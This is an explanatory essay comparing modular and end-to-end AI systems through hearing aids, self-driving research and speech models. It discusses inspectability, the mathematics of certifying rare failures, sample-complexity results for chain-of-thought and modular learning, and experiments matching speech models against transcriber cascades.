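# Modular and end-to-end AI systems: performance, inspection and trust

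## What modular and end-to-end systems are, and what inspecting them means

A modular AI system consists of parts with defined jobs, which pass each other outputs that a person can examine separately. An end-to-end system is trained as a whole to turn raw input into final output, and its designers do not specify any intermediate results. Engineers build cars, robots, speech assistants and chat assistants using both approaches, as well as several designs in between. The choice affects how a system fails when conditions change, and how much its users and overseers can find out about what it relied on.

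Hearing aids show the contrast between modular and end-to-end systems on a small scale. A wearer might go to a café to hear the pianist, but people are talking and cups are clattering around her.

Most hearing aids now on sale would handle this in steps. A classifier, a small program trained on recordings of known scenes, measures features of the incoming sound and computes a probability for each of a handful of listening environments. The aid then switches to the most likely environment's programme, a stored set of settings for amplification, microphone direction and noise reduction. *Environmental Classification in Hearing Aids* (Hayes, 2021) describes a version made by Unitron, Hayes's employer, with seven environments and more than 40 acoustic features. Such an aid would probably label the café something like "speech in noise". The matching programme typically points the microphones in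 one direction, cancels noise and reduces the low frequencies, so the piano sounds thin and distant.

An end-to-end aid has no such label. In *Audiovisual joint learning for end-to-end hearing aids*, Li, Tsao and colleagues (2026) built a network that takes in the noisy sound, video of the person talking and the wearer's audiogram (her hearing thresholds at six frequencies), and outputs amplified sound. It extends *NeuroAMP* (2025), a network that used only sound and the audiogram. They argue that in the usual two-stage aid, which cleans the speech and then amplifies it, the second stage amplifies the first stage's errors. In their listening tests, the network improved speech quality and intelligibility, most of all when other people were talking. But NeuroAMP's training target was the clean speech of one talker, amplified by a standard formula, and a network with that target learns to remove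 a pianist's playing as noise.

Both devices have failed the wearer. With the modular aid, she can open the phone app and switch to the music programme. Her audiologist can adjust that programme and, in Unitron's case, read a log of the hours spent in each environment. The log would show an hour of "speech in noise", which is a fair description of the café, but it would not record the piano or how the aid arrived at the label. *Auditory environment diversity quantified using entropy from real-world hearing aid data*, a study that used such labels as data, notes that the method is proprietary and could involve hundreds of parameters.

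With the end-to-end aid, the audiologist can measure the sound going in and coming out. The audiogram is the only setting specific to the wearer, and changing six hearing thresholds to restore the sound of a piano would distort everything else. To fix the problem, the manufacturer would have to retrain the network or add a new control.

### Misreading the scene and misjudging the wish

The café complaint may have arisen because the aid misidentified the situation, or because it identified the situation correctly but applied a preference the wearer did not have.

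Hayes tested how accurately hearing aids classify sound by playing 26 acoustic scenes through loudspeakers to premium aids from five manufacturers. The aids' classifications were compared with descriptions of the same scenes by 20 people with normal hearing. On simple scenes, the aids mostly agreed with the people. When music played alone at a moderate level, however, two of the five brands labelled it as something else at least 33% and 20% of the time, most often as speech in noise. Hayes calls this an indefensible miss because the aid then uses settings opposite to those a music listener would want.

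A better classifier would fix that, but it would not help when the same sound is wanted on one occasion and unwanted on another. *The Collaboration between Hearing Aid Users and Artificial Intelligence to Optimize Sound* (Balling, Mølgaard and colleagues, 2021) describes a person on a park bench near a playground, who may want to shut the noise out and work, or may need to listen for a child. The sound reaching the microphones is the same in both cases. The review *Hearing Aids*, whose author wears one, gives an example closer to the café, in which music mixed with several voices may be unwanted background in a restaurant or the reason for going to a jazz club. The author rates automatic scene classification somewhere between 5 and 8 out of 10, and the range is that wide because so little published work tests it in daily life.

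In practice the two errors are hard to separate, because manufacturers build assumptions about preference into the labels. In Hayes's food-court scene, the human listeners split almost evenly between "speech in noise" (47%) and "noise" (50%), while two brands leaned heavily one way and two the other. Hayes attributes this to the "give-up point", the level of difficulty at which a listener stops trying to follow speech and would rather have comfort. This point differs from wearer to wearer, but each manufacturer has to pick one. Unitron's classifier similarly favoured speech in seven scenes where the listeners reported speech and music together, classifying them as large-group conversation.

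Preferences can differ widely even within one situation. Balling and colleagues, all employees of the manufacturer Widex or its parent group, cite data on 189 adults whose preferred amplification spanned about 15 decibels even without the extreme cases. They also modelled the choices that users made in a Widex app for each activity. For transport, every predicted ideal setting fell into one cluster, which turned the sound down. For parties, 68% kept the middle frequencies and cut the bass and treble, while 23% turned everything down. For television, the four largest clusters together covered only 74%. The activity label is therefore a good guide to preference for transport but a poor one for television. In *Ecological Momentary Assessment to Obtain Signal Processing Technology Preference*, a pilot study of cochlear-implant users, two participants preferred the same setting whatever the acoustic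 scene.

A modular design can handle situation and preference separately. *A Switching Mechanism for Selecting Environment-Adaptive Personalized Gains in Hearing Aids* (Tasnim and Kehtarnavaz, 2026) describes a system in which one part recognises the background environment, including environments it has encountered before, and another recalls the amplification the wearer prefers there. In a test with four backgrounds, where the same recordings were repeated later, the system selected the correct profile after all 105 changes of environment. If the sound is wrong, an audiologist can check whether the aid misidentified the environment or recalled the wrong settings for the right one. The design cannot account for a wearer who goes to a café one day to hear the piano and another day to talk to a friend, because the background sounds the same on both days.

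### From separate modules to a single network

The contrast between the two designs goes back to driving research in the late 1980s. *ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) described a network that steered a van at Carnegie Mellon University. The network took in a coarse camera image and a grid of distances from a laser range finder, and passed them through just 29 hidden units to 45 output units, each of which stood for a different sharpness of turn.

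In this and every later system, training means showing the network examples and adjusting the strengths of its internal connections so that its output moves closer to the wanted one. Pomerleau used 1,200 simulated pictures of roads, each labelled with the correct turn. After half an hour of training, the network followed roads about as well as a system that colleagues had spent many months building by hand, although theirs drove twice as fast. In Pomerleau's words, "The data, not the programmer, determines the salient image features." The drawback was that at forks in the road, the network might output two conflicting directions and the steering would swing between them. The network had no list of detected roads that an engineer could consult, and no planner to choose one.

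In *DeepDriving*, Chen, Seff and colleagues (2015) called designs like ALVINN "behavior reflex". They contrasted them with "mediated perception", in which separate parts recognise lanes, cars and signs, and the system combines the results into a picture of the surroundings before deciding how to steer. They also noted that when there is a slow car ahead, one driver may follow it and another may overtake. A network that learns only from images and steering angles is then trained to steer differently in response to nearly identical images.

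Designs now spread over a range, and four points on it matter most.

In a system of **separately trained modules**, each part has its own training examples and its own measure of success. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) lists easier debugging and the ability to replace parts one at a time as advantages of this design. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) describes the work of building and maintaining the connections between parts as a significant drawback. A part may also score well on its own test but produce output that doesn't suit the next part. The standard example in speech assistants is the cascade, which transcribes speech to text and then passes the text to a language model.

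**Jointly trained modules** each keep their own task, but training adjusts them all together to reduce errors in the final output. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (2026) gives the driving systems MP3, UniAD and DiffStack as examples, and describes them as a way to be less opaque than a single network while keeping the benefit of training every part for one goal.

ALVINN and the audiovisual hearing aid each consist of one network. *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) describes how some driving networks of this kind also learn side tasks with readable results, such as detecting objects or estimating depth.

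In a system with **one network and an independent checker**, the checker sits outside the network and follows its own rules, and it can cap or block the network's output. A hearing aid, for example, could have a limiter that keeps the loudness below a set level whatever the network computes. Some carmakers put checkers around their driving networks for the same reason.

The terms "modular" and "end-to-end" don't reliably describe how a product is built. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that "end-to-end" now has too many meanings, and that many systems sold under the term keep a good deal of structure. Conversely, some current hearing aids move from a modular design towards an end-to-end one by using a network to map the sound to small changes in several settings at once, rather than simply picking the programme for the closest scene.

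One recent network shows that end-to-end training and adjustable parts can go together. Gonzalez, Frederiksen and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Multi-Task Learning for Adjustable Joint Noise Reduction*, trained a single network to produce two masks. A mask is a grid of multipliers, one for each moment and frequency. Mask N reduces noise and mask H compensates for the hearing loss, and the aid multiplies the incoming sound by N^a × H^b, where a and b are dials running from 0 to 1. At 0 a mask has no effect, because any number to the power 0 is 1. At 0.5, a cut of 20 decibels becomes a cut of 10. (A floor on the result keeps the aid from silencing anything completely.)

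This network scored 84.2 on a standard estimate of intelligibility, compared with 81.4 for a chain of two separately trained networks, and it had about half as many parameters. The dials mattered too, since the best single fixed setting was ideal for fewer than 6% of the combinations of scene and hearing loss. The network is still only a demonstration of a design, because it is too slow for a real device and no hearing-impaired listener has tried it yet.

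If the wearer turned dial a down to 0 in the café, the sounds of both the piano and the cups would come back. The recordings treated as noise in training came partly from a music collection, so the network has one dial for everything that is not speech.

### Four questions about inspectability

Inspectability is how far a person can read, check and correct what a system relied on when it acted. It is a matter of degree, and a system can have some aspects of it without others. It divides into four questions about the intermediate output, which is whatever one part of the system passes to the next, such as a transcript, a list of detected objects or a label for the user's situation.

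An intermediate output such as "speech in noise" is readable but coarse. *DNN-Based Frequency-Dependent Estimation of Speech, Music, and Noise Power in Acoustic Mixtures* (Lang, Haubner and colleagues, 2026) proposes a finer one for hearing aids, a running estimate of the separate shares of speech, music and noise in each frequency band. When used to detect speech, these estimates did almost as well as a specialised detector, with a balanced accuracy of 0.845 against 0.848. But the errors were largest when speech, music and noise were all present, as in the café, so a readable output can still be wrong. A single network can sometimes be read too. Pomerleau drew the connections of individual hidden units and could recognise one as a detector for the left edge of the road. Doing this by eye is feasible with 29 units, but not with the millions of parameters in the network of Gonzalez and colleagues.

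An explanation is causally faithful if it reports something the decision actually depended on. The way to test this is to alter the intermediate output and see whether the final output changes accordingly. A driving network that detects objects as a side task may display a box around a cyclist even though its steering depends on entirely different features. In the middle design that Chen and colleagues proposed, the steering does depend on the intermediate output. A network reduces the camera image to 13 numbers, such as the car's angle to the road and its distance from the lane markings. A hand-written controller then computes the steering as C × (angle − distance from lane centre ÷ road width), where C is a constant that varies with driving conditions, so anyone can calculate how a change in the angle would change the steering.

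Inspecting an interface includes checking whether any information bypasses it. In the driving game where Chen and colleagues tested their system, the controller received only the car's speed and the 13 numbers taken from the image. In current hearing aids, according to Lang and colleagues, several estimators run side by side, for the type of scene, the presence of speech, the level of noise and the direction of sounds, and all of them feed the controls. The scene label can therefore be correct and have an effect, yet account for only part of what the wearer hears. Concept layers are meant to prevent such bypasses by forcing a network's decision through units that stand for named human concepts. Even when nothing bypasses an interface, inspecting it shows only what crosses it. *Beyond Monolithic Models* (Schuler, Scotti and Mirandola, 2026) argues for checkpoints with declared formats between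 the parts of an AI system, but concedes that making the interface checkable does not guarantee that all the reasoning that follows is sound.

Whether a person can correct a system depends on who the person is and how soon the correction takes effect. The hearing-aid wearer in the café can change programme at once, while her audiologist can change the settings at the next visit. Schuler and colleagues describe a company's chat assistant that has to follow a new approval rule. If the old rule exists only in the model's training, changing it may mean retraining the model and testing everything again. But if the rule is kept in a separate, versioned set of constraints, staff can edit it and test only that boundary.

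People can sometimes correct a system without reading its internal settings. Balling and colleagues point out that people choose between two sounds much more consistently than they can describe what they want. The Widex hearing-aid app therefore has the wearer compare pairs of settings and indicate which she prefers and by how much, and it uses her answers to select the next pair. There are 2,197 possible settings and more than 2.4 million possible pairs, but the app stops after 24 comparisons at most. The wearer never sees a label or a gain curve. If the wearer agrees, her audiologist can see which programmes she made and how often she uses them.

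This matters for trust because systems meet conditions their training did not cover. A context shift is a difference between the conditions a system was trained in and those it is used in. Its effect can be mild. The average error of Lang and colleagues' network rose from 1.40 to 1.71 decibels when they applied it to recordings from other collections. The effect can also be severe. Pomerleau warned that a network would drive poorly if its training examples lacked the variety of conditions found on the road. Calibrated trust means relying on a system when it is right and not when it is wrong. A wearer who has learned in a quiet tea room to leave every setting on automatic will carry that habit into the jazz club. A visible label gives her a chance to notice the change if she looks at it and understands it.

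### What each kind of evidence can show

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016), in *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, proved that in some cases an end-to-end system needs exponentially more examples than a modular one. Their argument requires certain parts to fail nearly independently of each other, and no proof can establish whether the parts of a particular car do so.

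Controlled experiments hold the task and data fixed and vary the system's design, so they are the best evidence of what the design contributes, but they are only as reliable as the score they use. Gonzalez and colleagues compared their network with a noise-reduction network followed by a conventional amplification formula. Their network scored higher on estimated intelligibility (84.2 versus 74.5) but lower on estimated sound quality (49.0 versus 72.0). The quality score applies the same conventional formula to its reference signal, which gives an advantage to any system that uses that formula.

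Researchers can study a system's effect on people through experiments, surveys, interviews and records of products in use. The Widex app has been studied in all of these ways except interviews, and the results differ. In blind laboratory tests, participants rated the sound quality of their personalised settings above that of the hearing aid's ordinary settings, but found no significant gain in speech clarity. Such tests can isolate a cause, but they usually involve few people and an artificial task. In a survey of 118 wearers, 53 had tried the app, and more than 70% of those reported an improvement in at least one listening environment. These were self-reports from people who had chosen to try it. The usage records are far larger, covering 31,772 programmes made in about a year. Thousands of these were for conversation, although participants in the laboratory tests had found no significant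 gain in speech clarity.

Balling and colleagues take the saved programmes as a sign that the app helps with speech in noise, perhaps because a more comfortable sound leaves more attention for the words. They may be right, but people open the app when they are already dissatisfied, and the records have no comparison group. We therefore can't tell from the records whether people saved programmes because speech was clearer, because the sound was more comfortable, or because they were satisfied at having done something about the problem.

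## Mathematical arguments for and against splitting a system into parts

The exponential saving that Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua proved for modular systems is mainly a result about testing. Both worked at Mobileye, which supplies driver-assistance systems, and a carmaker has to know how rarely such a system fails before relying on it. The algebra is short and easier to check than the assumptions, which deserve close scrutiny, all the more because Mobileye had a commercial interest.

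### Certifying a very rare failure

Let ε be the highest failure rate a carmaker will accept. Suppose a tester only has to decide whether a system's failure rate is at most ε or at least 2ε. A system with a rate of 2ε fails on average once in 1/(2ε) examples. With far fewer examples than that, the tester will probably see no failures in either case, and so can't tell a good system from a bad one. The test therefore takes on the order of 1/ε examples, or about a million if ε is one in a million. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect training to take several orders of magnitude more.

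With a modular design, the tester can also look at the parts. In their example, one part detects vehicles anywhere in the camera image, and another reacts to any detected vehicle in a dangerous position, such as directly ahead. A failure then requires two events: a vehicle is in a dangerous position (z₂), and the detector misses it (z₁). The probability of both is

P(z₁ and z₂) = P(z₂) × P(z₁ | z₂),

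where P(z₁ | z₂) is the miss rate among vehicles in dangerous positions. They assume that this is no higher than the miss rate for vehicles in general. Vehicles directly ahead are close and so easier to detect, and the rare types that a detector is likelier to miss turn up more often at the side of the road. On that assumption the probability of failure is at most P(z₂) × P(z₁), and the tester can estimate the two numbers separately.

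To allow for some dependence, they call z₁ "c-approximately independent" of z₂ if P(z₁ | z₂) ≤ c × P(z₁). With c = 1.1, one event makes the other at most 10% likelier. If a failure requires T events, each c-approximately independent of the ones before it, then

P(failure) ≤ c^T × P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T).

If three events each have a probability of 10⁻⁶ and c = 1.1, the product of the probabilities is 10⁻¹⁸ and 1.1³ is 1.331, so the failure rate is at most about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁸.

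The tester still has to establish the 10⁻⁶ figures. If an event never occurs in m random examples, a standard bound puts its probability at no more than 4 ln(1/δ)/m, where δ is the accepted risk of being wrong. Making the bound hold for T events at once changes 1/δ to T/δ. For three events and 95% confidence, about 16 million examples without a single occurrence are enough. A direct test of the whole system to a rate of 10⁻¹⁸ would take on the order of 10¹⁸ examples. At ten camera frames a second, that is the difference between 19 days and about three billion years. (Successive frames resemble each other, so a real test would take longer in both cases.)

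This gap concerns checking a finished system, although the paper's title refers to training. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, also describe the gap this way, and add that the earlier paper gives no explicit setting in which supervising the parts makes an infeasible training problem feasible.

The saving also comes more from redundancy than from splitting itself, because a failure requires all T events to occur. Two complete end-to-end networks, built separately, would fit the formula with T = 2 if the car braked whenever either network signalled it to brake. When any single part can spoil the result, the failure rates add instead of multiplying. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound for a full system has this additive form. If all the parts work at least half the time, the system's failure rate is at most twice the sum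 of the parts' failure rates, plus the probability that the system fails even though every part has worked.

They assume that this last term is close to zero, and give a sudden tyre explosion as an example of what it covers. The term also covers design mistakes like the one in the café, where every part of the hearing aid can work as intended and the wearer still can't hear the piano. Finding such mistakes requires testing the whole system, not just its parts, and certifying that these failures are rarer than ε again takes on the order of 1/ε examples.

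### When the parts share a cause of failure

Suppose a car has two detectors, and each misses 0.05% of objects in clear air and 5% in fog. Within either condition, a miss by one detector makes a miss by the other no likelier. If 1% of objects appear in fog, each detector misses about 0.1% of objects overall. A tester who assumed independence would multiply 0.001 by 0.001 and conclude that both miss the same object once in a million. The actual rate is

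0.99 × 0.0005² + 0.01 × 0.05² ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻⁵,

which is 25 times higher. Nearly all of it comes from the fog.

| Share of objects in fog | Each detector's miss rate | Both miss, assuming independence | Both miss, actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.10% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20% | 1.04% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |

In Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's terms, c is about 25 here, far above 1.1. Adding a third detector of the same kind would make a joint miss only about 20 times rarer, compared with 1,000 times if the detectors missed objects independently. If the carmaker certifies the pair where fog is rare and then sells the car where 20% of objects appear in fog, joint misses will be 500 times as common as certified. This increase comes from a context shift, with no change in either detector.

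A tester could discover the dependence in this example, because 200,000 objects would produce about five joint misses, compared with 0.2 if the misses were independent. But the check becomes impractical at the failure rates the argument was meant for. If each part fails once in a million examples, the tester needs around a million failures of the first part to show that the second part fails in only about one in a million of those cases. Collecting that many failures takes about 10¹² examples, and testing the pair directly would take just as many.

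The case for independence must therefore rest on knowledge of how the parts work, such as whether the same weather affects both sensors. Splitting does help a tester account for a shared cause, but only one that somebody has thought of. If the tester suspects fog, a few thousand foggy examples are enough to measure a 5% miss rate, and the tester can then recalculate the joint rate for any climate, as in the table.

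### Errors that add up and information that disappears

Redundant detectors can catch each other's misses, but in many modular systems each stage depends on the one before. If three stages are each right 95% of the time, their errors are independent, and any error makes the final result wrong, then the system is right about 86% of the time (0.95³). For the system to be right 95% of the time, each stage would have to be right about 98.3% of the time.

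If errors at different stages are not independent, the chain could do slightly worse or considerably better. Wies and colleagues use a bound that holds however the errors are related. The final error rate is at most the sum of the stages' error rates, each measured with correct inputs. Three 5% error rates therefore give at most 15%. If all three stages fail on the same inputs, the final error rate is only 5%. Fog that affects every stage can therefore help a chain by concentrating the errors in fewer cases, although it makes redundant detectors less reliable. A later stage may also correct an earlier one. A language model that receives "wreck a nice beach" from a transcriber may well work out that the speaker said "recognise speech", particularly if its training included that transcriber's typical mistakes.

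A stage can also do its own job perfectly and still discard something that a later stage needs. The data-processing inequality, a basic theorem of information theory, sets the limit. Let X be the raw input, Y the thing the system has to work out, and Z an intermediate output computed from X alone. Write I(Y; X) for the mutual information between Y and X, meaning the average reduction in uncertainty about Y from knowing X. Then

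I(Y; Z) ≤ I(Y; X).

The intermediate output can't hold more information about the target than the raw input did, and later processing can't restore what is missing. Suppose a user answers "fine" to a speech assistant's suggestions. Half the time the user is sincere and half the time annoyed, and the tone of voice always shows which. The recording carries one bit of information about what the user meant, but a perfect transcript carries none, because it reads "fine" in both cases. In a cascade, the language model receives only the transcript, so it has to guess or use the rest of the conversation.

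This objection to modular systems is weaker than it may seem, because the inequality applies equally to the hidden layers of an end-to-end network, which also compute their values from the input and discard some information. End-to-end training adjusts those layers to keep whatever reduces the final error on the training examples, whereas the designers of a cascade decide in advance to keep the words. For a request to set a ten-minute timer, the words are probably all that matters, in which case the two sides of the inequality are equal. The theorem also doesn't account for how hard the information is to find, and a learner with limited data may do better with a short transcript than with a long recording that contains the same information. Experiments are needed to measure how much the loss of tone harms the performance of real speech assistants.

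If the designers know that tone matters, they can restore the missing bit by adding a tone label to the transcript. They can also send the recording to the later stage alongside the transcript. This keeps all the information, but some of it then reaches the later stage without appearing in the readable transcript.

### Whether the split fits the problem

Research on business decisions offers a more precise criterion for choosing between separate and joint training. Suppose a shop must decide how many newspapers to order. It can fit a model of demand to past sales and then use the model to calculate the best order. Or it can choose the model's parameters so that the resulting orders would have cost the least. Researchers call the separate approach estimate-then-optimise and the joint approach integrated estimation and optimisation.

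*Estimate-Then-Optimize versus Integrated-Estimation-Optimization versus Sample Average Approximation* (2023) compares the separate and joint approaches by regret, the gap between the decision made and the best possible one. If the family of models includes the true pattern of demand and there is enough data, the separate approach has lower regret, both on average and across the whole distribution. If no model in the family is right, the joint approach has lower regret. A third method, which uses no demand model and picks the order quantity that would have worked best on past data, has the highest regret in the first case and the lowest in the second. Elmachtoub, Lam and Lan (2025), in *Dissecting the Impact of Model Misspecification in Data-Driven Optimization*, extended the comparison to limited data and to models that are wrong to varying degrees. They found that the separate approach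 can keep its advantage when the model is only nearly right.

For a modular system, this means separate training is a good choice when the designers have described the problem well. It also shows a drawback of joint training that regret does not measure. If the true demand has spikes that the model can't represent, joint training may pick a poor description of demand because it leads to good orders. A shopkeeper who reads that intermediate output as a forecast will be misled.

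A split that fits the task can also reduce the amount of data needed. Covering one range of values at ten points takes ten examples, while covering every combination of nine such ranges takes a billion. But if the target is the sum of nine functions of one variable each, about 90 may be enough. *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity* (Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) works out a version of this for neural networks. In its model, the number of examples needed grows exponentially with the dimension of the task for an undivided network, but does not depend on the dimension for a modular network in which each module receives only a low-dimensional part of the input.

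The proof treats networks as linear functions of their parameters, adds the modules' outputs together and assumes that the task has the same structure. In practice, training also has to determine which piece of the task each module handles. When Boopathy and colleagues trained networks from random starting weights to predict sums of sine waves, the ordinary modular network did worse than the undivided one. They then added a procedure that searches for the right pieces before the main training, and the resulting modular network did better than both earlier networks. The amount of data it needed still grew with the dimension, which they attribute to the difficulty of training.

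Parts can also work side by side, each for a different kind of input. *A Theoretical Framework for Modular Learning of Robust Generative Models* (2026) combines several fixed generative models, each trained on its own source of data, through a small "gate" that decides how much weight each model gets for a given input. Cortes, Mohri and Zhong proved that there is a single gate whose error, for every mixture of the known sources, is at most the worst model's error plus the logarithm of the number of models. The amount of data needed to fit the gate depends mainly on the gate's complexity, which can be far lower than that of the models.

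This guarantee covers one kind of context shift, a change in the proportions of familiar conditions, such as fog going from 1% to 20%. It would not cover snow if none of the models had learned from snow. Cortes and colleagues also argue that the gated system can beat one large model retrained on all the data, if the sources differ enough. That claim is less convincing because their main text compares the gated system's error on the mixture with the single model's average error on the separate sources, which is a different measure. The penalty they attribute to the single model also comes from an identity that holds for any model, including the gated one.

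### Learning everything at once or step by step

All of this assumes that training succeeds. In *Limits of End-to-End Learning*, Glasmachers (2017) tried to make end-to-end training fail on tasks whose parts are easy to learn. He built a small module that must reproduce one of ten input symbols after passing it through four hidden units. The module has 94 adjustable weights and learns easily on its own. He then stacked several modules and trained them together. Each additional module made training take roughly ten times longer, and with five modules, eight of ten runs had not succeeded after a billion updates.

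Glasmachers then added the same modules on top of a network that recognised handwritten digits with about 99.3% accuracy. With one module added, accuracy stayed near 99%. With two, only three runs in ten learned to recognise all the digits, and with four, no run learned anything. Starting with well-tuned image filters did not help. He argues that this happens because the correction each module receives during training has passed through all the others, and is close to meaningless while they are still random.

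In a third test, a simulated robot had to plan five moves ahead across a small grid. One part learned how the grid worked and another learned to choose moves. Each part learned flawlessly when trained alone, but when trained together they succeeded in 47 of 100 runs. In the other 53, the robot soon settled into turning on the spot, which avoided penalties but kept it from exploring the grid enough to learn a better plan.

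These experiments show that end-to-end training can fail even when a good solution exists and every part is easy to learn, but they don't show that it usually fails. Glasmachers calls the problems "somewhat contrived" and describes the paper as primarily a position paper. The stacked modules repeatedly pass all information through a narrow bottleneck, and engineers have since trained far larger networks end to end. He also offers no general method for training parts separately.

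*Modularizing Deep Learning via Pairwise Learning With Kernels* (Duan, Yu and Príncipe, 2020) proves that a two-part classifier trained one part at a time can reach the same minimum training error as one whose parts are trained together. The first part learns from pairs of examples that belong to different classes, and then stays fixed while the second part learns to name the classes. In a test on small photographs in ten classes, the second part reached 94.88% accuracy with one labelled image per class and 94.93% with all 50,000 labels, although the first part had already learned from pairs of images. Separate training does not have to reduce accuracy, at least for two parts and this kind of task.

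There are also tasks that a model can feasibly learn only with labels for the intermediate steps. Wies and colleagues studied one called bit-subset parity. The input is a string of ones and zeros, and the answer depends on whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or an even number of ones. The learner has to discover which positions count. Neural networks learn by gradual improvement, which doesn't work here because leaving out a single relevant position makes the answer no better than a coin toss.

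The task becomes easy if the training examples include intermediate steps. If the relevant positions contain 1, 0, 1 and 1, for example, the first pair has an odd number of ones and the second pair an even number, so the total is odd. Each step depends on only two earlier values. Wies and colleagues proved that with these steps, a simple recurrent network, which processes a sequence one item at a time, can learn the task in a number of updates that grows polynomially with the length of the string. Without the steps, the number grows exponentially for standard gradient descent, in which every update uses the full training data. In their experiments, a Transformer (the type of network behind current language models) learned the 32-bit version easily with the steps, but had learned nothing after more than two million updates without them.

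They then extended the result to any function that a computer can calculate in polynomial time, provided the training data show enough of the calculation's steps. Under standard assumptions from cryptography, some of these functions are impossible to learn efficiently from inputs and answers alone. However, somebody has to know the right steps and supply labels for them. For parity, the number of labelled steps grows with the length of the string, and Wies and colleagues leave open whether a small, fixed number would be enough. They also say it is unclear which practical tasks need such labels.

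Joshi, Vardi and colleagues (2025), in *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought*, considered the amount of data separately from the amount of computation. They studied a language model that applies one rule repeatedly, adding a symbol each time, and gives the last of T symbols as its answer. The earlier symbols are its chain of thought. The amount of data the learner needs depends on the richness of the family of possible rules, measured by its VC dimension, which is the largest number of inputs for which the family can produce every possible pattern of yes-or-no answers.

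For a task with T steps, the number of training examples needed can grow in proportion to T times the VC dimension if the data include only final answers, but it grows with the VC dimension times log T if they include the steps. For a VC dimension of 100 and 1,000 steps, that is roughly 100,000 examples versus 1,000, ignoring constants and the required accuracy. This gap is a worst case. For a finite family of rules, Joshi and colleagues also give a bound that does not depend on T, even when the data include only final answers.

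The reduction in data also depends on using the same rule at every step. In a typical modular system the parts do different jobs, as a hearing aid's classifier and amplifier do. The number of examples needed to learn such a system generally grows in proportion to the number of steps, even if the training data show every step, so most of the advantage over end-to-end learning disappears. The advantage in computation remains. Joshi and colleagues prove that for one simple family of rules, a computer can learn efficiently from the steps but not from the answers alone, again under a standard hardness assumption.

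They also constructed a case in which the whole system is easier to learn than one of its steps. The step is a rule that contains a hidden list of D yes-or-no entries. Given the number of an entry in a particular format, the rule outputs that entry, and given anything else, it outputs 0. The system applies this rule twice. The first application adds a symbol to the input, and the result is never in the right format, so the second application always outputs 0. Learning the two-step system takes no examples, because the answer never changes. Learning the single step takes at least about D/2 examples, because the learner has to discover the list. A team that insisted on an accurate intermediate output would put all its effort into learning a list that has no effect on the result. Something similar could happen in a hearing aid whose classifier distinguishes two environments that use the same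 settings.

A correct final answer doesn't guarantee correct steps either. Joshi and colleagues score the learner only on the last symbol, as does *Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (2026), which studies how the amount of data needed changes with the number of steps. *Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) counts one wrong symbol anywhere in the chain as a failure, and notes that the guarantees for the two standards can differ. Anyone who plans to check the system by reading its steps needs a guarantee under this stricter standard.

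### What each argument assumes

| Argument | Favours | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tests can certify very rare failures | Splitting | A failure requires several nearly independent events, and the system almost never fails when every part works |
| Modular networks need fewer examples | Splitting | The task divides into small pieces, and training finds them |
| Labelled steps make hard tasks learnable | Splitting | Somebody knows useful steps and can label them, and the system's inputs resemble the training examples |
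| Separate estimation leads to better decisions | Splitting | The designers' model of the problem is right or nearly right, and there is enough data |
| Errors accumulate along a chain | End-to-end | An error in one part spoils the result, and later parts do not correct it |
| An intermediate output loses information | End-to-end | The lost information matters to the task, and nothing else carries it |
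| Joint training leads to better decisions | End-to-end | The designers' model is wrong enough to affect the decision |

None of these conditions depends on whether people understand the parts. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's bound would still hold if the parts exchanged numbers that nobody could interpret, as the two parts in Duan and colleagues' classifier do. In *Context-Adaptive Inference*, Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved that, for squared error, linear output layers and fixed features, explicitly adjusting a model's parameters to the context and adapting to it implicitly amount to the same calculation. Under those conditions, the choice between them does not affect the predictions. An auditor might still prefer the explicit version because it shows which context the system assumed, but the proof does not address what the auditor can do with that information.

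## Experiments that build the same task both ways and change the conditions

Experiments can measure how much a speech assistant loses when a transcript leaves out the tone of voice. Ideally, researchers would build two assistants from the same language model and training data, one as a cascade and one as a single network, and test both in quiet and in noise. Two speech studies come fairly close to this. In most experiments on robots and cars, the two designs also learned from different data, so it is harder to tell whether the design or the training produced the result.

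### Does a speech model behave like a cascade?

A speech language model takes in audio and answers in text without first transcribing it. Developers often build one by attaching an audio network to an existing language model. Ultravox, for example, contains Llama-3.1-8B, and Qwen2-Audio contains Qwen2-7B. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (Billa, 2026) points out that this makes it easy to run an unfair comparison. If Qwen2-Audio loses to a cascade that uses the newer Qwen2.5-7B, the gap may come entirely from the newer model's better reasoning.

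Billa paired the language model inside each of three speech models with a separate transcriber, Whisper, to build a matched cascade. If the words alone are enough for a task, the speech model and its cascade should give the same answers, including the same mistakes. Billa chose three tasks of this kind: sorting news items into four topics, judging whether a film review is positive, and answering common-sense questions with five options. Tone of voice should help in two further tasks, naming the emotion in lines from the sitcom *Friends* and spotting sarcasm in television clips.

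Two systems can have the same accuracy and still fail on different examples, so Billa compared their answers one by one. The measure, Cohen's κ, corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

With four equally common topics, two systems would agree about 25% of the time by chance. If they agree on 95% of the items, κ, which corrects for chance agreement, is 0.70/0.75, or 0.93. Ultravox and its matched cascade reached a κ of 0.93 on news, 0.78 on common sense and 0.75 on sentiment. Between Ultravox and the cascade with Qwen2.5, κ on common sense was only 0.65, so part of the apparent difference in design came from the language model.

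When Ultravox and its cascade both misclassified a news item, they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. In 81% of those cases, they had the words right and the error came from the language model. For instance, both classified a story about iTunes selling a Band Aid song as business instead of science and technology.

Billa calls Ultravox "near-indistinguishable" from its cascade, but that description fits the news task better than the other two. Two cascades with the same language model, one using a large version of Whisper and the other a small one, agreed at 0.93 or above on all three tasks. Ultravox's agreement with its cascade was well below that on two of them.

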